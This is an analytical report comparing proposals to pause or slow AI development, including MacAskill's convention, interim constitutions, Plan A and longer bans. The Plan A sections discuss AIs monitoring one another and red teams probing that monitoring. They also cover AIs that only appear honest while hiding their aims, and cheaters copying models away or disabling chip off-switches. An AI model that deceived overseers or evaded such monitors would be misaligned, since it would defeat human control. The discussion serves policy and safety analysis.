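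The objection applies more to a constitution than to a pause on training AI. A pause mostly forbids something, and when it ends people can do what they could do before. An interim constitution gives people offices, rights and perhaps resources, and those who benefit will want to keep them. If a one-year constitution let some countries mine the asteroids, they would arrive at the renegotiation richer than everyone else. Their wealth would then make renewal easier, regardless of what people had concluded on reflection.

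Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a mild historical example. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States got a quick interim agreement on favourable terms by promising to renegotiate later. It held 60.1% of the voting shares, although important decisions needed more than a simple majority. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, while the interim agreement was still in force. Talks on the permanent agreements began that year, and the agreements took effect in 1973.

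MacAskill counts Intelsat as a success for temporary commitments, since the first agreements weren't final and this made other countries more willing to join. The agreements were later renegotiated, which is evidence that interim rules don't always become permanent. But Intelsat went on to face competition from national systems in the 1970s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, while a country that used interim rules to claim most of the Solar System might never face any.

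A better test of whether people are sliding into lock-in is whether they could still reverse their decisions at the end of each period. A second year has kept the delegates' options open if they could still reverse every important decision of the past year. But even if every document is marked "interim", the arrangement is becoming permanent if each renewal leaves fewer decisions that they could reverse.

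### What happens if nobody decides

The chance of renewal can depend heavily on what happens by default when each period ends. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless people renew it. Under MacAskill's one-month pause, development likewise resumes unless the decision-makers extend the pause. The alternative is a pause that continues until someone ends it.

The two rules differ when decision-makers can't agree. Suppose that at the end of each period there is a 40% chance that they agree to continue, a 20% chance that they agree to stop and a 40% chance of deadlock. A pause with a sunset clause then has a 40% chance of continuing each time, and one that continues by default has an 80% chance, although opinions are the same in both cases. If every period lasts a month, the expected length is 1.7 months under the first rule and five under the second. If the first period lasts a month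 and each later period is twice as long as the one before, the expected length is five months under the first rule and has no limit under the second, because rp is above 1.

The default matters even more if many countries each have a veto. If ten governments are each 95% likely to support renewal, and decide independently, all ten will support it only about 60% of the time. If the pause instead continued until all ten voted to end it, it would almost never end. A pause that needs unanimity is therefore either fragile or nearly permanent, depending on the default.

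In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill supports sunset clauses for major new laws and institutions in general. He suggests that people should have to reauthorise them after a set period such as 20 years, particularly on questions that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide, like AI rights and the use of space. He quotes a letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living generation. Forethought's essay also suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. If an intelligence explosion fitted a century of progress into a decade, a 20-year law would span two centuries' worth of change.

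However, when a sunset clause ends a leader's emergency powers, people get their options back, but the end of a pause on AI lets developers take steps that may be impossible to reverse. So someone who wants humanity to have time to reflect could consistently want emergency powers to lapse by default and a pause on AI to continue by default.

Ending a pause too early is also harder to undo than ending it too late. A government that renews for one month too many loses a month. If it stops a month too early, it can pause again, but it can't remove whatever developers have built and copied in the meantime. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested combining the pause with separate blocks on the most irreversible steps, such as launching space probes that copy themselves. With those blocks in place, a lapse would do less damage and the choice of default would matter less.

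But fewer people would agree to start a pause that continues by default than one with a sunset clause. Suppose governments would accept the first kind a tenth of the time and the second half the time. The table also includes a mixed rule, under which the pause lapses after the first month unless people renew it. If they do, it continues until they end it. The table assumes equal months and the same chances of agreement and deadlock as before.

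| Rule | Chance it starts | Expected length, counting failures to start | Chance of reaching a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lapses unless renewed | 50% | 0.8 months | 1 in 48,000 |
| Continues unless ended | 10% | 0.5 months | 1 in 116 |
| Lapses once, then continues | 50% | 1.5 months | 1 in 47 |

On these numbers, the sunset clause gives more pause time on average than the rule that continues by default, but almost no chance of a long pause. It is the better of the two if a month or two of reflection would be enough, and a poor choice if people need a year. The mixed rule does better than both, but only if opponents are as willing to accept it as they are to accept an ordinary sunset clause. If OscarD is right about how they would react, they would notice that the default changes after the first month and oppose the pause from the start.

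## A one-month international convention before rapid AI progress

A country that pauses alone can renew the pause only while it still has a lead, so a long pause needs other countries to stop too. MacAskill has proposed using the first month to bring them in. Forethought published his note *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* in January 2026, as unfinished work on a line of research he doesn't currently plan to continue. Under his plan, the United States would halt frontier AI development for a month as an intelligence explosion began. During that month, it would host a convention where countries that had also halted would help draft treaties on what comes next.

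### How the convention would run

Governments would need a way to tell when to call the convention. MacAskill suggests a set of guideline measures, such as AI benchmarks, investment in AI and figures for the wider economy, with a panel of leading experts making the final decision. The panel is needed because a fixed measure can go out of date. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a proposal for an international threshold that combines demonstrated abilities with the computation used to train a model, starting at about 10^26 to 10^27 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations. A trigger based on computation alone would therefore probably have gone off more than a year ago. The share of AI research done by AI systems would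 be a better guide.

The US would promise the pause in advance. MacAskill thinks a planned event would give think tanks a reason to prepare and politicians and campaigners a clear moment to act, which gradual acceleration doesn't provide. But one president's promise may not bind the next. He suggests that AI researchers could form a union whose members would keep working after the threshold only if the US kept its word. That might work early on, but the union would lose its power as AI took over its members' jobs, which would be happening at the threshold.

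Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably stopped frontier development too. They would also have to avoid aggressive acts such as stealing model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. MacAskill mainly has China and some European countries in mind. Their delegates would give their views, but he thinks the US would probably keep the last word because he doubts that a more equal arrangement is politically feasible.

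His analogy is the founding of the United Nations. He says that membership was partly a reward for siding against the Axis powers, and that the US wrote almost all of the Charter. The history supports the first claim. Countries had to declare war on the Axis by 1 March 1945 to be invited to the San Francisco Conference, and Turkey and Egypt did so in the last week of February. However, joining the war required very little of them by then, whereas China would have to give up a month of AI progress and prove that it had. The second claim is too strong. American officials did much of the early drafting, but Britain, the Soviet Union and China negotiated over the proposals in 1944, and fifty countries amended them at San Francisco. That conference took two months, even though the delegates arrived with a draft.

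MacAskill's delegates would have half that time and a longer agenda:

- limits on further AI development, perhaps through limits on energy use, and how much to invest in AI safety
- who may have superintelligence, and what safeguards it needs before release
- new weapons of mass destruction, and very advanced persuasion and surveillance
- resources that become valuable on Earth, such as deuterium in the oceans for fusion power, and in space
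- what rights digital beings have, and which kinds people may create
- how to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police, and how to give people economic power once AI can do their jobs
- issues that nobody has thought of yet

If the delegates took the ten items on MacAskill's full list in turn, they would have three days for each. He expects much of the work to happen beforehand, as it often does with national constitutions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe systems. A convention could start from proposals like this one.

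He wants one convention for all these topics because the treaties would affect each other. A limit on energy use to slow AI, for example, could conflict with a treaty on ocean solar power. Combining the topics would also let countries trade a concession on one for a gain on another, although a dispute over one could hold up the rest. If a month wasn't enough, the delegates could extend the convention or agree to put off particular steps, such as claiming resources in space.

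### When to call it

The convention has to start before AI takeover becomes a serious risk and before one country is far more powerful than the others. MacAskill wants other countries to still be able to threaten to steal the leader's model weights, refuse to sell it essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. Without such threats, the US would have much less reason to listen to them. But if the convention starts too early, politicians won't believe that an intelligence explosion is near, and AI won't yet be much help to the delegates.

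There might be no moment that meets all these conditions. AI that could help people negotiate ten treaties in a month might also be good enough to do most AI research, so the intelligence explosion would already be well under way. Political agreement could also come late. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI warned in its first report that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). MacAskill's experts would face the same problem, so they would probably have to call the pause while many governments still doubted them.

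The experts would then risk false alarms. If they met every three months during the five years before an intelligence explosion, with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring one each time, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Even at 1% per meeting, the chance would be 18%. The first false alarm would waste only a month, but governments might refuse to stop the next time. When the signs are unclear, the experts could call an ordinary conference without a pause. MacAskill says that earlier conferences would be compatible with his plan.

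### The more ambitious version

The convention in Forethought's bootstrapping essay, which came out three months earlier, would give other countries a bigger role and happen later.

| | Convention on the intelligence explosion | Global constitutional convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | An intelligence explosion is beginning | Human-level AI exists and does what its operators intend |
| Who attends | Countries that verifiably pause | Every country |
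| Who decides | Probably the US | The delegates, under rules that MacAskill leaves open |
| Result | A series of treaties | A constitution for the world after human-level AI |
| If a month isn't enough | Extend the convention | Adopt a constitution for a year, then renegotiate |

The constitutional convention would have better AI advisers because it starts later. But by then the leading country might be so far ahead that nobody could threaten it and it had little need to share power with everyone else. The convention on the intelligence explosion avoids this by starting earlier, but leaves the US in charge.

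In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill told Wiblin (2026) why that worries him. He thinks any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during this period, but five are unlikely all to do so. If each had an independent 20% chance, all five would become authoritarian only about three times in 10,000. The real chance would be higher, since the same technology would tempt leaders in all five. More importantly, the other four protect against this only if they have real power. If they can only give advice, the chance that an authoritarian government has the last word is still 20%.

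MacAskill told Wiblin that he admires the US Constitutional Convention for locking in a process that allows experiments, rather than locking in a particular outcome. A constitution that expires after a year would leave even more open, because delegates could change the process too. He hasn't ruled out giving other countries more power in the newer plan, but he thinks the loss of political feasibility is decisive.

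### Objections and replies

A country that is about to gain an overwhelming advantage may not want to stop for a month. MacAskill replies that pausing would make its rivals less likely to steal its model weights, cut off its supplies or attack first. This is a good reason as long as those threats are real, and today they partly are. Supplies could be cut off, for example, because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. MacAskill also expects leaders to be nervous about an upheaval that might remove them from power, and to care about more than narrow national interest. These replies explain why the US might accept a convention that requires it to give up little, but other countries would gain less from such a pause.

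Another objection is that the US could ignore the treaties once it had all the power. MacAskill says it might choose to keep them anyway, which is possible but gives other countries no security. His better reply is that the treaties could include means of enforcement, such as a rule that further AI development must happen in an international project. Other countries would need to have that project running before the US no longer needed them, and the pause gives them only a month.

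He accepts that the League of Nations and the UN have been weak, but points to narrower treaties that worked: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization. All of these took more than a month to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol took about nine months, and the trade agreement more than seven years. The trade rules also work partly because countries can retaliate with tariffs, but tariffs wouldn't deter a country that produced most of the world's goods.

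Some critics think the plan is pointless because leaders who see the intelligence explosion coming will act anyway, and those who don't see it coming will refuse to pause. MacAskill answers that advocates can make leaders more likely to see the explosion coming and respond well. Some leaders may also see it coming but have no idea what to do, and a ready-made plan would help them most.

The plan also depends on the speed of AI progress. If an intelligence explosion took only days or weeks, it could be over before the delegates met. MacAskill concedes this but thinks such a fast explosion is very unlikely. His best guess is that progress would speed up over months or a few years. Because delegates would take time to gather, he suggests that countries could agree beforehand to pause as soon as the experts announce that the threshold has been reached. A one-month pause might then end before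 the delegates had done much, so they would have to be ready to travel, or the month would have to start when the convention opened.

MacAskill sees no significant downside to holding the convention if progress were slower. A reader on the EA Forum disagreed, worried that governments might wait for an intelligence explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually. MacAskill partly answers this in his reply to a different proposal, to regulate everything as soon as possible. He calls that the most compelling alternative to his plan, but expects a planned convention to encourage more regulation beforehand. This is plausible for think tanks, which would have a date to prepare for, but politicians might use the convention as an excuse to put off difficult votes.

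The same reader pointed out that some countries might promise more because they expected never to have to keep their promises. Those promises would make an agreement easier to reach, but the countries would have a strong reason to break them if the threshold were met.

### How long the lead is

The reply that the US could safely pause for a month depends on its lead being well over a month. MacAskill admits that a month might be too long if the lead were only a few months, but he assumes the lead will be long enough. Most estimates from 2026 support that assumption for the first month of a pause.

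Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* mentions a joint US-UK assessment that put a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. These figures mostly compare released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because US companies often keep their best models private for longer.

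*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a contrary estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from about 15% earlier in the year. But a difference in scores doesn't measure how many months a country is behind, and the choice of test matters a lot. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but performed more like a model from eight months earlier on CAISI's, some of which aren't public.

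If China carried on at full speed, a one-month pause would use up about a seventh of the average US lead. It would use up a quarter of the shortest lead that Epoch AI found, and two one-month extensions would then leave the US only one month ahead. The argument that the US lead is long enough to allow a pause therefore holds for the first month but not for a long extension. The estimates also describe the current lead, whereas the plan depends on the lead when the intelligence explosion begins.

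A pause might set the US back less than these sums suggest, because Chinese companies learn from American models. One method is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges of this kind. The ChinaTalk author estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US so closely. If American companies stopped producing better models, their rivals would have less to copy. The effect might be small in a single month, since the existing models would still be available.

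One objection is that a pause gives rivals an extra month to steal model weights. MacAskill replies that rivals would gain more from joining the convention than from acting aggressively. That might be true if the convention gave them real power, but it is doubtful if they could only advise. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that companies can also distil a model without its weights, so guarding the weights doesn't prevent distillation. MacAskill's admission rule would therefore need to specify whether distillation counts as aggression.

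The people who have to approve the pause may not think even a long lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be and getting no clear answer. Many wanted a bigger lead first. If that attitude lasts, a lead of seven or even 14 months wouldn't be enough for the US to promise a one-month pause.

### Temporary constitutions in practice

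A one-year constitution would give delegates more time, so they would not have to settle everything in a month. South Africa and Nepal each adopted an interim constitution and set a deadline for a permanent one. The comparison is this report's, not MacAskill's, and it is only a rough guide because each case involved a single country with its own courts and army.

South Africa's negotiators agreed on an interim constitution in 1993, and it took effect with the first democratic election in April 1994. It gave the new parliament two years to write a permanent constitution, which needed a two-thirds majority and had to follow 34 principles the negotiators had already settled. Under the interim constitution, if parliament deadlocked, a panel of experts would look for a compromise, then voters would decide in a referendum, and if that failed there would be a new election. Parliament adopted a text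 in May 1996, just before the deadline. The Constitutional Court found that the text broke some of the principles and sent it back, and the corrected version took effect in February 1997.

Nepal elected a 601-member Constituent Assembly in April 2008, which gave itself two years to write a constitution. According to IDSA's *Nepal* (2012), all 11 of its committees submitted draft reports, but members couldn't agree on a constitution by the deadline. They extended their term four times, by a year, three months, three months and six months. They had about 18 major disputes, and the hardest was over federalism. I-CONnect's *Nepal's Constitutional Future* (2012) describes the main question as whether to divide the country along ethnic lines.

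The Supreme Court tried to stop the extensions. It ruled that the assembly couldn't extend its term by more than six months, Republica reported in May 2011 in *CA can't be extended more than 6 months*. That November the court declared that the next extension would be the last, and that failure should lead to a new election, a referendum or some other constitutional arrangement, according to The Hindu. The assembly still missed the deadline, and the prime minister dissolved it in May 2012. A second assembly finished the constitution in September 2015, after the interim one had been in place for more than eight years.

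MacAskill hopes for extensions in which people discover that they have more to think about, whereas Nepal's parties mostly knew what they disagreed on and used their extensions to keep bargaining. The extra time did help with some problems, such as bringing the former Maoist fighters into the national army. IDSA thought the court should have allowed another extension, partly because the assembly had also been busy choosing governments. Nepal had five prime ministers in those four years. But South Africa's parliament also had to run the country while it wrote a constitution, so this can't fully explain Nepal's delay.

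A more important difference is that South Africa's negotiators had settled many of the hardest questions before the two years began. Nepal's negotiators had left federalism open, and they didn't reach a deal even with six months' notice of a final deadline. An AI convention would therefore do better if governments agreed on a few principles before the threshold, including what happens in a deadlock. One principle could be that no country's AI may help anyone overthrow a democratic government. However, South Africa had a court that could reject a text that broke the principles, and nobody could force the US to obey such a court.

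South Africa's interim constitution also gave any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly a right to cabinet posts until 1999. Even this temporary guarantee reassured parties that expected to lose the election. A similar guarantee would reassure a weaker country much less if AI could make the US far more powerful before the guarantee expired. If a one-year constitution followed a one-month pause, AI development could continue for a year before the renegotiation, and by then the US might not need anyone's agreement. For the delegates to renegotiate on similar terms, the limits on AI development would have to last as long as the constitution.

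## Slowing AI development for a decade or more

A month is too short for governments to set up ways to enforce a treaty, so some researchers want a much longer slowdown that starts before AI can improve itself quickly. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. In their group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI either wiped out humanity or gave a few people permanent power. Plan A is their recommendation for what governments should do instead, not a prediction.

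In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US election, and the new president offers China a deal. Without the deal, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030. Under the deal, AI improves slowly until the mid-2030s, when it is as good as top human experts in almost every profession. Governments hold it at that level for several years, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

### The deal

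Kokotajlo explained the deal's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is to buy time. Governments would ban companies from letting AI automate AI research as fast as possible, so that progress would continue at roughly the pace of the past few decades.

The second is open research. Companies would publish how they train their models, including the activity logs of their training data centres. Conversations with customers would run in separate data centres and stay private. Kokotajlo compares this openness to ingredient labels on food. People could see which values a company had trained into its AI instead of taking the company's word for it.

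The third is to spread AI widely. If nobody can race ahead and everyone publishes their methods, companies in many countries will catch up with the leaders, and no small group will control all the best AI. The fourth is to keep progress reversible by destroying the data centres built under the deal if the deal collapses.

China has good reason to accept, since it is behind and the deal would bring it close to a tie. The US would give up most of its lead. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, notes that the US would start with ten times as much computing power as China and have less than twice as much by 2040. In return, the US would get more safety and some protection against a president or company using AI to take over the country.

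It's less clear how the two governments would make decisions once they had a deal. They are supposed to raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no real decision procedures. A more sympathetic essay, *Total research transparency would be nice*, treats open research as the main way governments would settle on rules, because everyone could see the same evidence. That would help with disputes about facts, but not if both governments agreed that a new model carried a 2% risk and only one of them thought this acceptable.

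Kokotajlo expects something looser than a treaty, with hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, similar to the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The two countries coordinated well without trusting each other. But they had a common enemy and fell out soon after defeating it, whereas this deal would have to last at least ten years.

### How rivals would check on each other

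Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, describes the checks in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of those to data centres the other side could inspect. New chips would be easier to control because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the rest through sales records.

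The authors think this would account for 98.5% of chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare and cost several billion dollars at first, then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Each government would have to assume that its rival had hidden the other 1.5% and was using it to build dangerous AI. According to the paper, a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends on how much computing power such a project needs, which nobody knows. The secret project could also read everything the legitimate companies published.

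A commenter under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replied that researchers have rarely found huge improvements that work with far less computing power than the leading companies use. This is reassuring, but the leading companies could always buy more chips, so they had much less reason to look for such improvements than a secret project that couldn't.

### Fast growth during a slowdown

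An expert-level AI is like a human expert who works faster and costs less, and factories could double the number of these AIs once or twice a year. Most of the economy would eventually grow at a similar rate. In the story, governments find this so destabilising that they limit growth to about one doubling a year by selling permits for computing power and robots. They pay the proceeds to citizens, since only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

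US output still grows by more than 80% a year from 2033. Without a shared limit, a modest difference in growth rates could quickly upset the balance of power. In Alexander's example, the US economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the US economy has grown

(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

times as much as China's.

The growth cap isn't one of the four principles, and the deal could start without it. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the cap will be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit on robots per person would shrink China's lead in robots. The US would object to a limit based on the number each country already has, because it would preserve that lead. The review suggests leaving the cap for a separate agreement a year or two later.

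### Pausing at expert level

In the story, governments stop AI development at expert level because people can still tell whether an AI that capable has done a task properly. Kokotajlo's plan for the pause starts with controlling the AIs. AIs from different companies watch each other, and teams of testers try to get past the monitoring so that others can fix its weaknesses. Researchers then study the AIs' faults and retrain the AIs until they are honest as far as anyone can tell. Finally, these AIs do most of the research on making superintelligence safe.

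Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem in a decade on their own. With the help of a billion honest AIs thinking 100 times faster than people, he thinks they could plausibly solve it in a few years. If the researchers failed, governments could extend the pause for as long as necessary.

He expects critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, to think the plan would fail earlier. In their view, the people in charge would probably approve AIs that only seemed honest, and those AIs would then do the safety research. Extra time wouldn't fix this unless it gave researchers a better way to detect dishonesty. Because Kokotajlo accepts that an AI could hide its real aims until it was too late, he wants researchers to use part of the slowdown to redesign AI systems so that people can follow their reasoning.

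### Why a later race would be faster

Holding AI at expert level doesn't stop companies from building data centres. If the deal broke down, they could restart the race with far more computing power than they had at the beginning. Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood.

By his reading of the plan's figures, total computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and more slowly from 2034. The authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. So an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take less time the longer the deal had lasted.

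| Deal collapses after | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 5 times | 4 months |
| Two years | 25 times | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Three years | about 100 times | 2 weeks |
| Ten years | about 10,000 times | less than a day |

The last row extrapolates a long way from a rough rule, and some experiments might take longer than a day however many chips were available. But even the second row would leave governments very little time to react. A company that broke the rules could also immediately start using published techniques that regulators had banned as too dangerous.

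Fear of a rival doing this could be enough to end the deal. If one secret project could reach superintelligence in a week, a government that suspected its rival of starting one would be tempted to start its own. Under the proposal, governments would therefore be able to destroy whatever they have built since the deal began. Doing so would return them to roughly their 2030 computing power, so a resumed race would be no faster than the one they had avoided.

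### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Under this proposal, called mutually assured compute destruction, the US would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them without attacking American soil. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them coded permission. China would build its data centres in a country such as Canada and depend on American permission in the same way.

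Davidson worries that neither side could act quickly enough against a cheat, which might copy its best models to a safe place before losing its data centres, or secretly disable the off switch in its chips. He worries even more that they would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter them from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy their data centres in return. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, since a country that kept them could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, those would make up most of the physical economy.

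The threat also seems less believable against the US than against China. Both countries would keep their old chips in storage, and the US would have ten times as many. If China cheated and both sides destroyed their new data centres, the US would get its old lead back. If the US cheated, China would have to punish it by returning to a race with a tenth as many chips as the US.

Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically when they detect a violation. A cheater would then have less reason to hope that its rival would hesitate. But a false alarm could destroy most of two economies, and a 1% annual chance of a false alarm would add up to about 10% over ten years.

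He leans towards a different kind of slowdown, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. A collapse would then be less dangerous because there would be less spare computing power. One drawback is that bigger models may be easier to make safe than more efficient ones, whose reasoning could be harder for people to read. Better software would also be easier for secret projects to copy. His main argument is that governments can lift the ban later if it isn't working, but would find it very hard to demolish trillions of dollars' worth of factories once they were built.

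The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* isn't convinced that a faster intelligence explosion is much more dangerous. The reviewer thinks the danger depends more on how much people know about making AI safe when the explosion starts, and they would know more after several years of research. AI companies and governments might also choose not to go at full speed.

### The odds

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at about 5% to 20%. He recalled a figure of roughly 15% for the chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry it out, though the authors' answers differ. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. They are guesses, but even the plan's supporters think it is unlikely to happen and risky if it does. Kokotajlo backs it because he thinks losing control of AI is more likely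 than not if the race continues.

Someone who thinks the race is less dangerous might reasonably reject the same deal. Let n be the risk of catastrophe without a deal, h the risk if the deal holds and c the risk if it collapses. If a collapse is worse than no deal, the deal reduces the total risk only if its chance of holding is greater than

(c − n) / (c − h)

Suppose a pessimist puts the three risks at 70%, 10% and 90%. The deal is then worth trying if it has more than a 25% chance of holding. For an optimist who puts them at 10%, 3% and 30%, the threshold is 74%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Davidson's objection matters most to people who think AI would probably go well anyway. If the reviewer is right that a collapse after years of research would be no worse than racing now, the deal is worth trying however likely it is to fail.

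Some people reject the plan because they don't expect superintelligence soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the loudest objection and in some ways the best. If they are right, the ceiling on AI might not stop anything for years, but companies would still have to publish their research and build their data centres abroad. Those requirements would do some harm, though much less than failing to slow AI development if superintelligence is near.

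### What the decade is for

Plan A mostly buys time for technical safety research, though Alexander also describes a debate alongside it about whether AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. He expects the debate to end with countries, companies or individuals giving their AIs different values, and the AIs bargaining over conflicts. Most questions about the long-term future, including who gets which galaxies, wait until after 2040. Superintelligent AIs would then answer whichever philosophical questions have answers and advise governments on the rest.

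This is close to Ord's order of safety first and reflection later. But around 2040 governments would also give AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, while elected leaders and the Chinese leadership continued to run everyday policy. The aim is to stop a coup or war from ruining everything, so the arrangement has to be hard to undo. People would therefore need to settle some of the hardest questions before the handover, especially whose orders the AIs should follow and when they should refuse.

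They would have to do this while the economy nearly doubled every year and most of them lost their jobs. Kokotajlo expects this to be bewildering and frightening, because people would still think at their usual speed. Honest AI advisers would help, and he also wants governments to ban AI that is extremely good at persuasion. Even so, ten such years would probably give people less time to reflect than ten ordinary years.

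Alexander thinks waiting would be much safer after the handover, because the AIs would prevent wars and broken agreements. If they said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, he would give them that time. The plan's longest wait would therefore come after people had given up some control.

For people who care mainly about those alive today, the plan has a big advantage because expert-level AI could do medical research during the pause. Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. In Bostrom's model, a longer pause is acceptable when people are less likely to die during it, so a slowdown that improves medicine is much easier to defend on a person-affecting view than one that doesn't.

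### Bans with no end date

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose halting dangerous AI progress until it can resume without catastrophic risk. A coalition led by the US and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. The halt is for technical safety, so it could end before people agree on what a good future would be.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports going ahead. Requiring public support would give people a say in whether to build superintelligence, but the statement doesn't include a process for working out what they want it for.

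Plan A considers a near-complete halt, which it calls Plan S, the best alternative to its own proposal. Under Plan S, people would keep using existing AI, but research on better AI would become as taboo as human cloning, and progress would slow at least tenfold. If superintelligence had been two years away at the old pace, a tenfold slowdown would put it about 20 years away. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that a taboo would be enough and thinks governments would need intrusive surveillance to slow research that much.

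Kokotajlo is sympathetic to Plan S, partly because people wouldn't have to live through so much social change. He thinks even today's AI would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did, but that is far gentler than an economy that nearly doubles every year. Plan S would be better for anyone who wants calm and time for a public debate. He still prefers Plan A because he worries that a new president could cancel any deal, and researchers would make faster progress on safety before that happened under Plan A.

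Alexander gives other reasons not to wait too long. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and the START treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI, and the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics would keep adding up. If a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, 36% of lasting 20 and 8% of lasting 50. Governments could keep extending Plan A's pause, as Kokotajlo promises, but they would be relying on the deal for longer, and the secret project with 1.5% of the chips would get closer to an intelligence explosion.

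### Enhancing human intelligence first

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI and philosophy, wants a pause for a different reason. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. The approaches he listed were to try to answer them in advance, to work out how philosophical reasoning works and build that into AI, to have AI learn it from humans, or to hold a long reflection.

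He favours combining a pause on AI with work on enhancing human intelligence, because people may not be able to solve these problems at their present level of ability. Engineers find out that a bridge is badly designed when it falls down, but a civilisation could act on a mistaken theory of value for millions of years without noticing. Delegating the problems to AI is also hard if people can't tell a correct philosophical argument from a persuasive one. Under Plan A, researchers could test whether an AI was honest, but an honest AI might still be bad at philosophy.

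Waiting for human enhancement is the reason for a long halt that is most directly about deciding what the future should be. It also requires one of the longest halts, because the most plausible methods involve choosing or editing the genes of embryos, and those children would have to grow up. If the technology took ten years to develop and people began research at 25, the first would start after 35 years. A deal with a 5% yearly chance of collapse would have only about a 17% chance of lasting that long. A 50% chance would require a yearly risk of about 2%. Enhancing adults safely would shorten the wait considerably, but it looks harder to achieve.

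Greater intelligence might not be enough either. Clever people can defend bad values very well, and parents or governments who chose which children to enhance might also try to choose those children's loyalties. Dai's argument is much weaker if most moral mistakes come from selfishness rather than bad reasoning.

### An extra year or two

Other proposals ask for far less than a decade. They include the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 and an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published that September. Amodei called for "an extra year or two". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace and seeking cooperation between countries. These are mainly ways to make AI development safer, and they leave for later the question of what people should do with superintelligence.

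Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year, because researchers may have to stop and redo their work several times. Bostrom's model is more favourable to a short delay, but that result depends on his guess about how soon safety research would slow down.

A year or two is very little time to decide what the future should be. South Africa's parliament took two years to write a constitution for one country.

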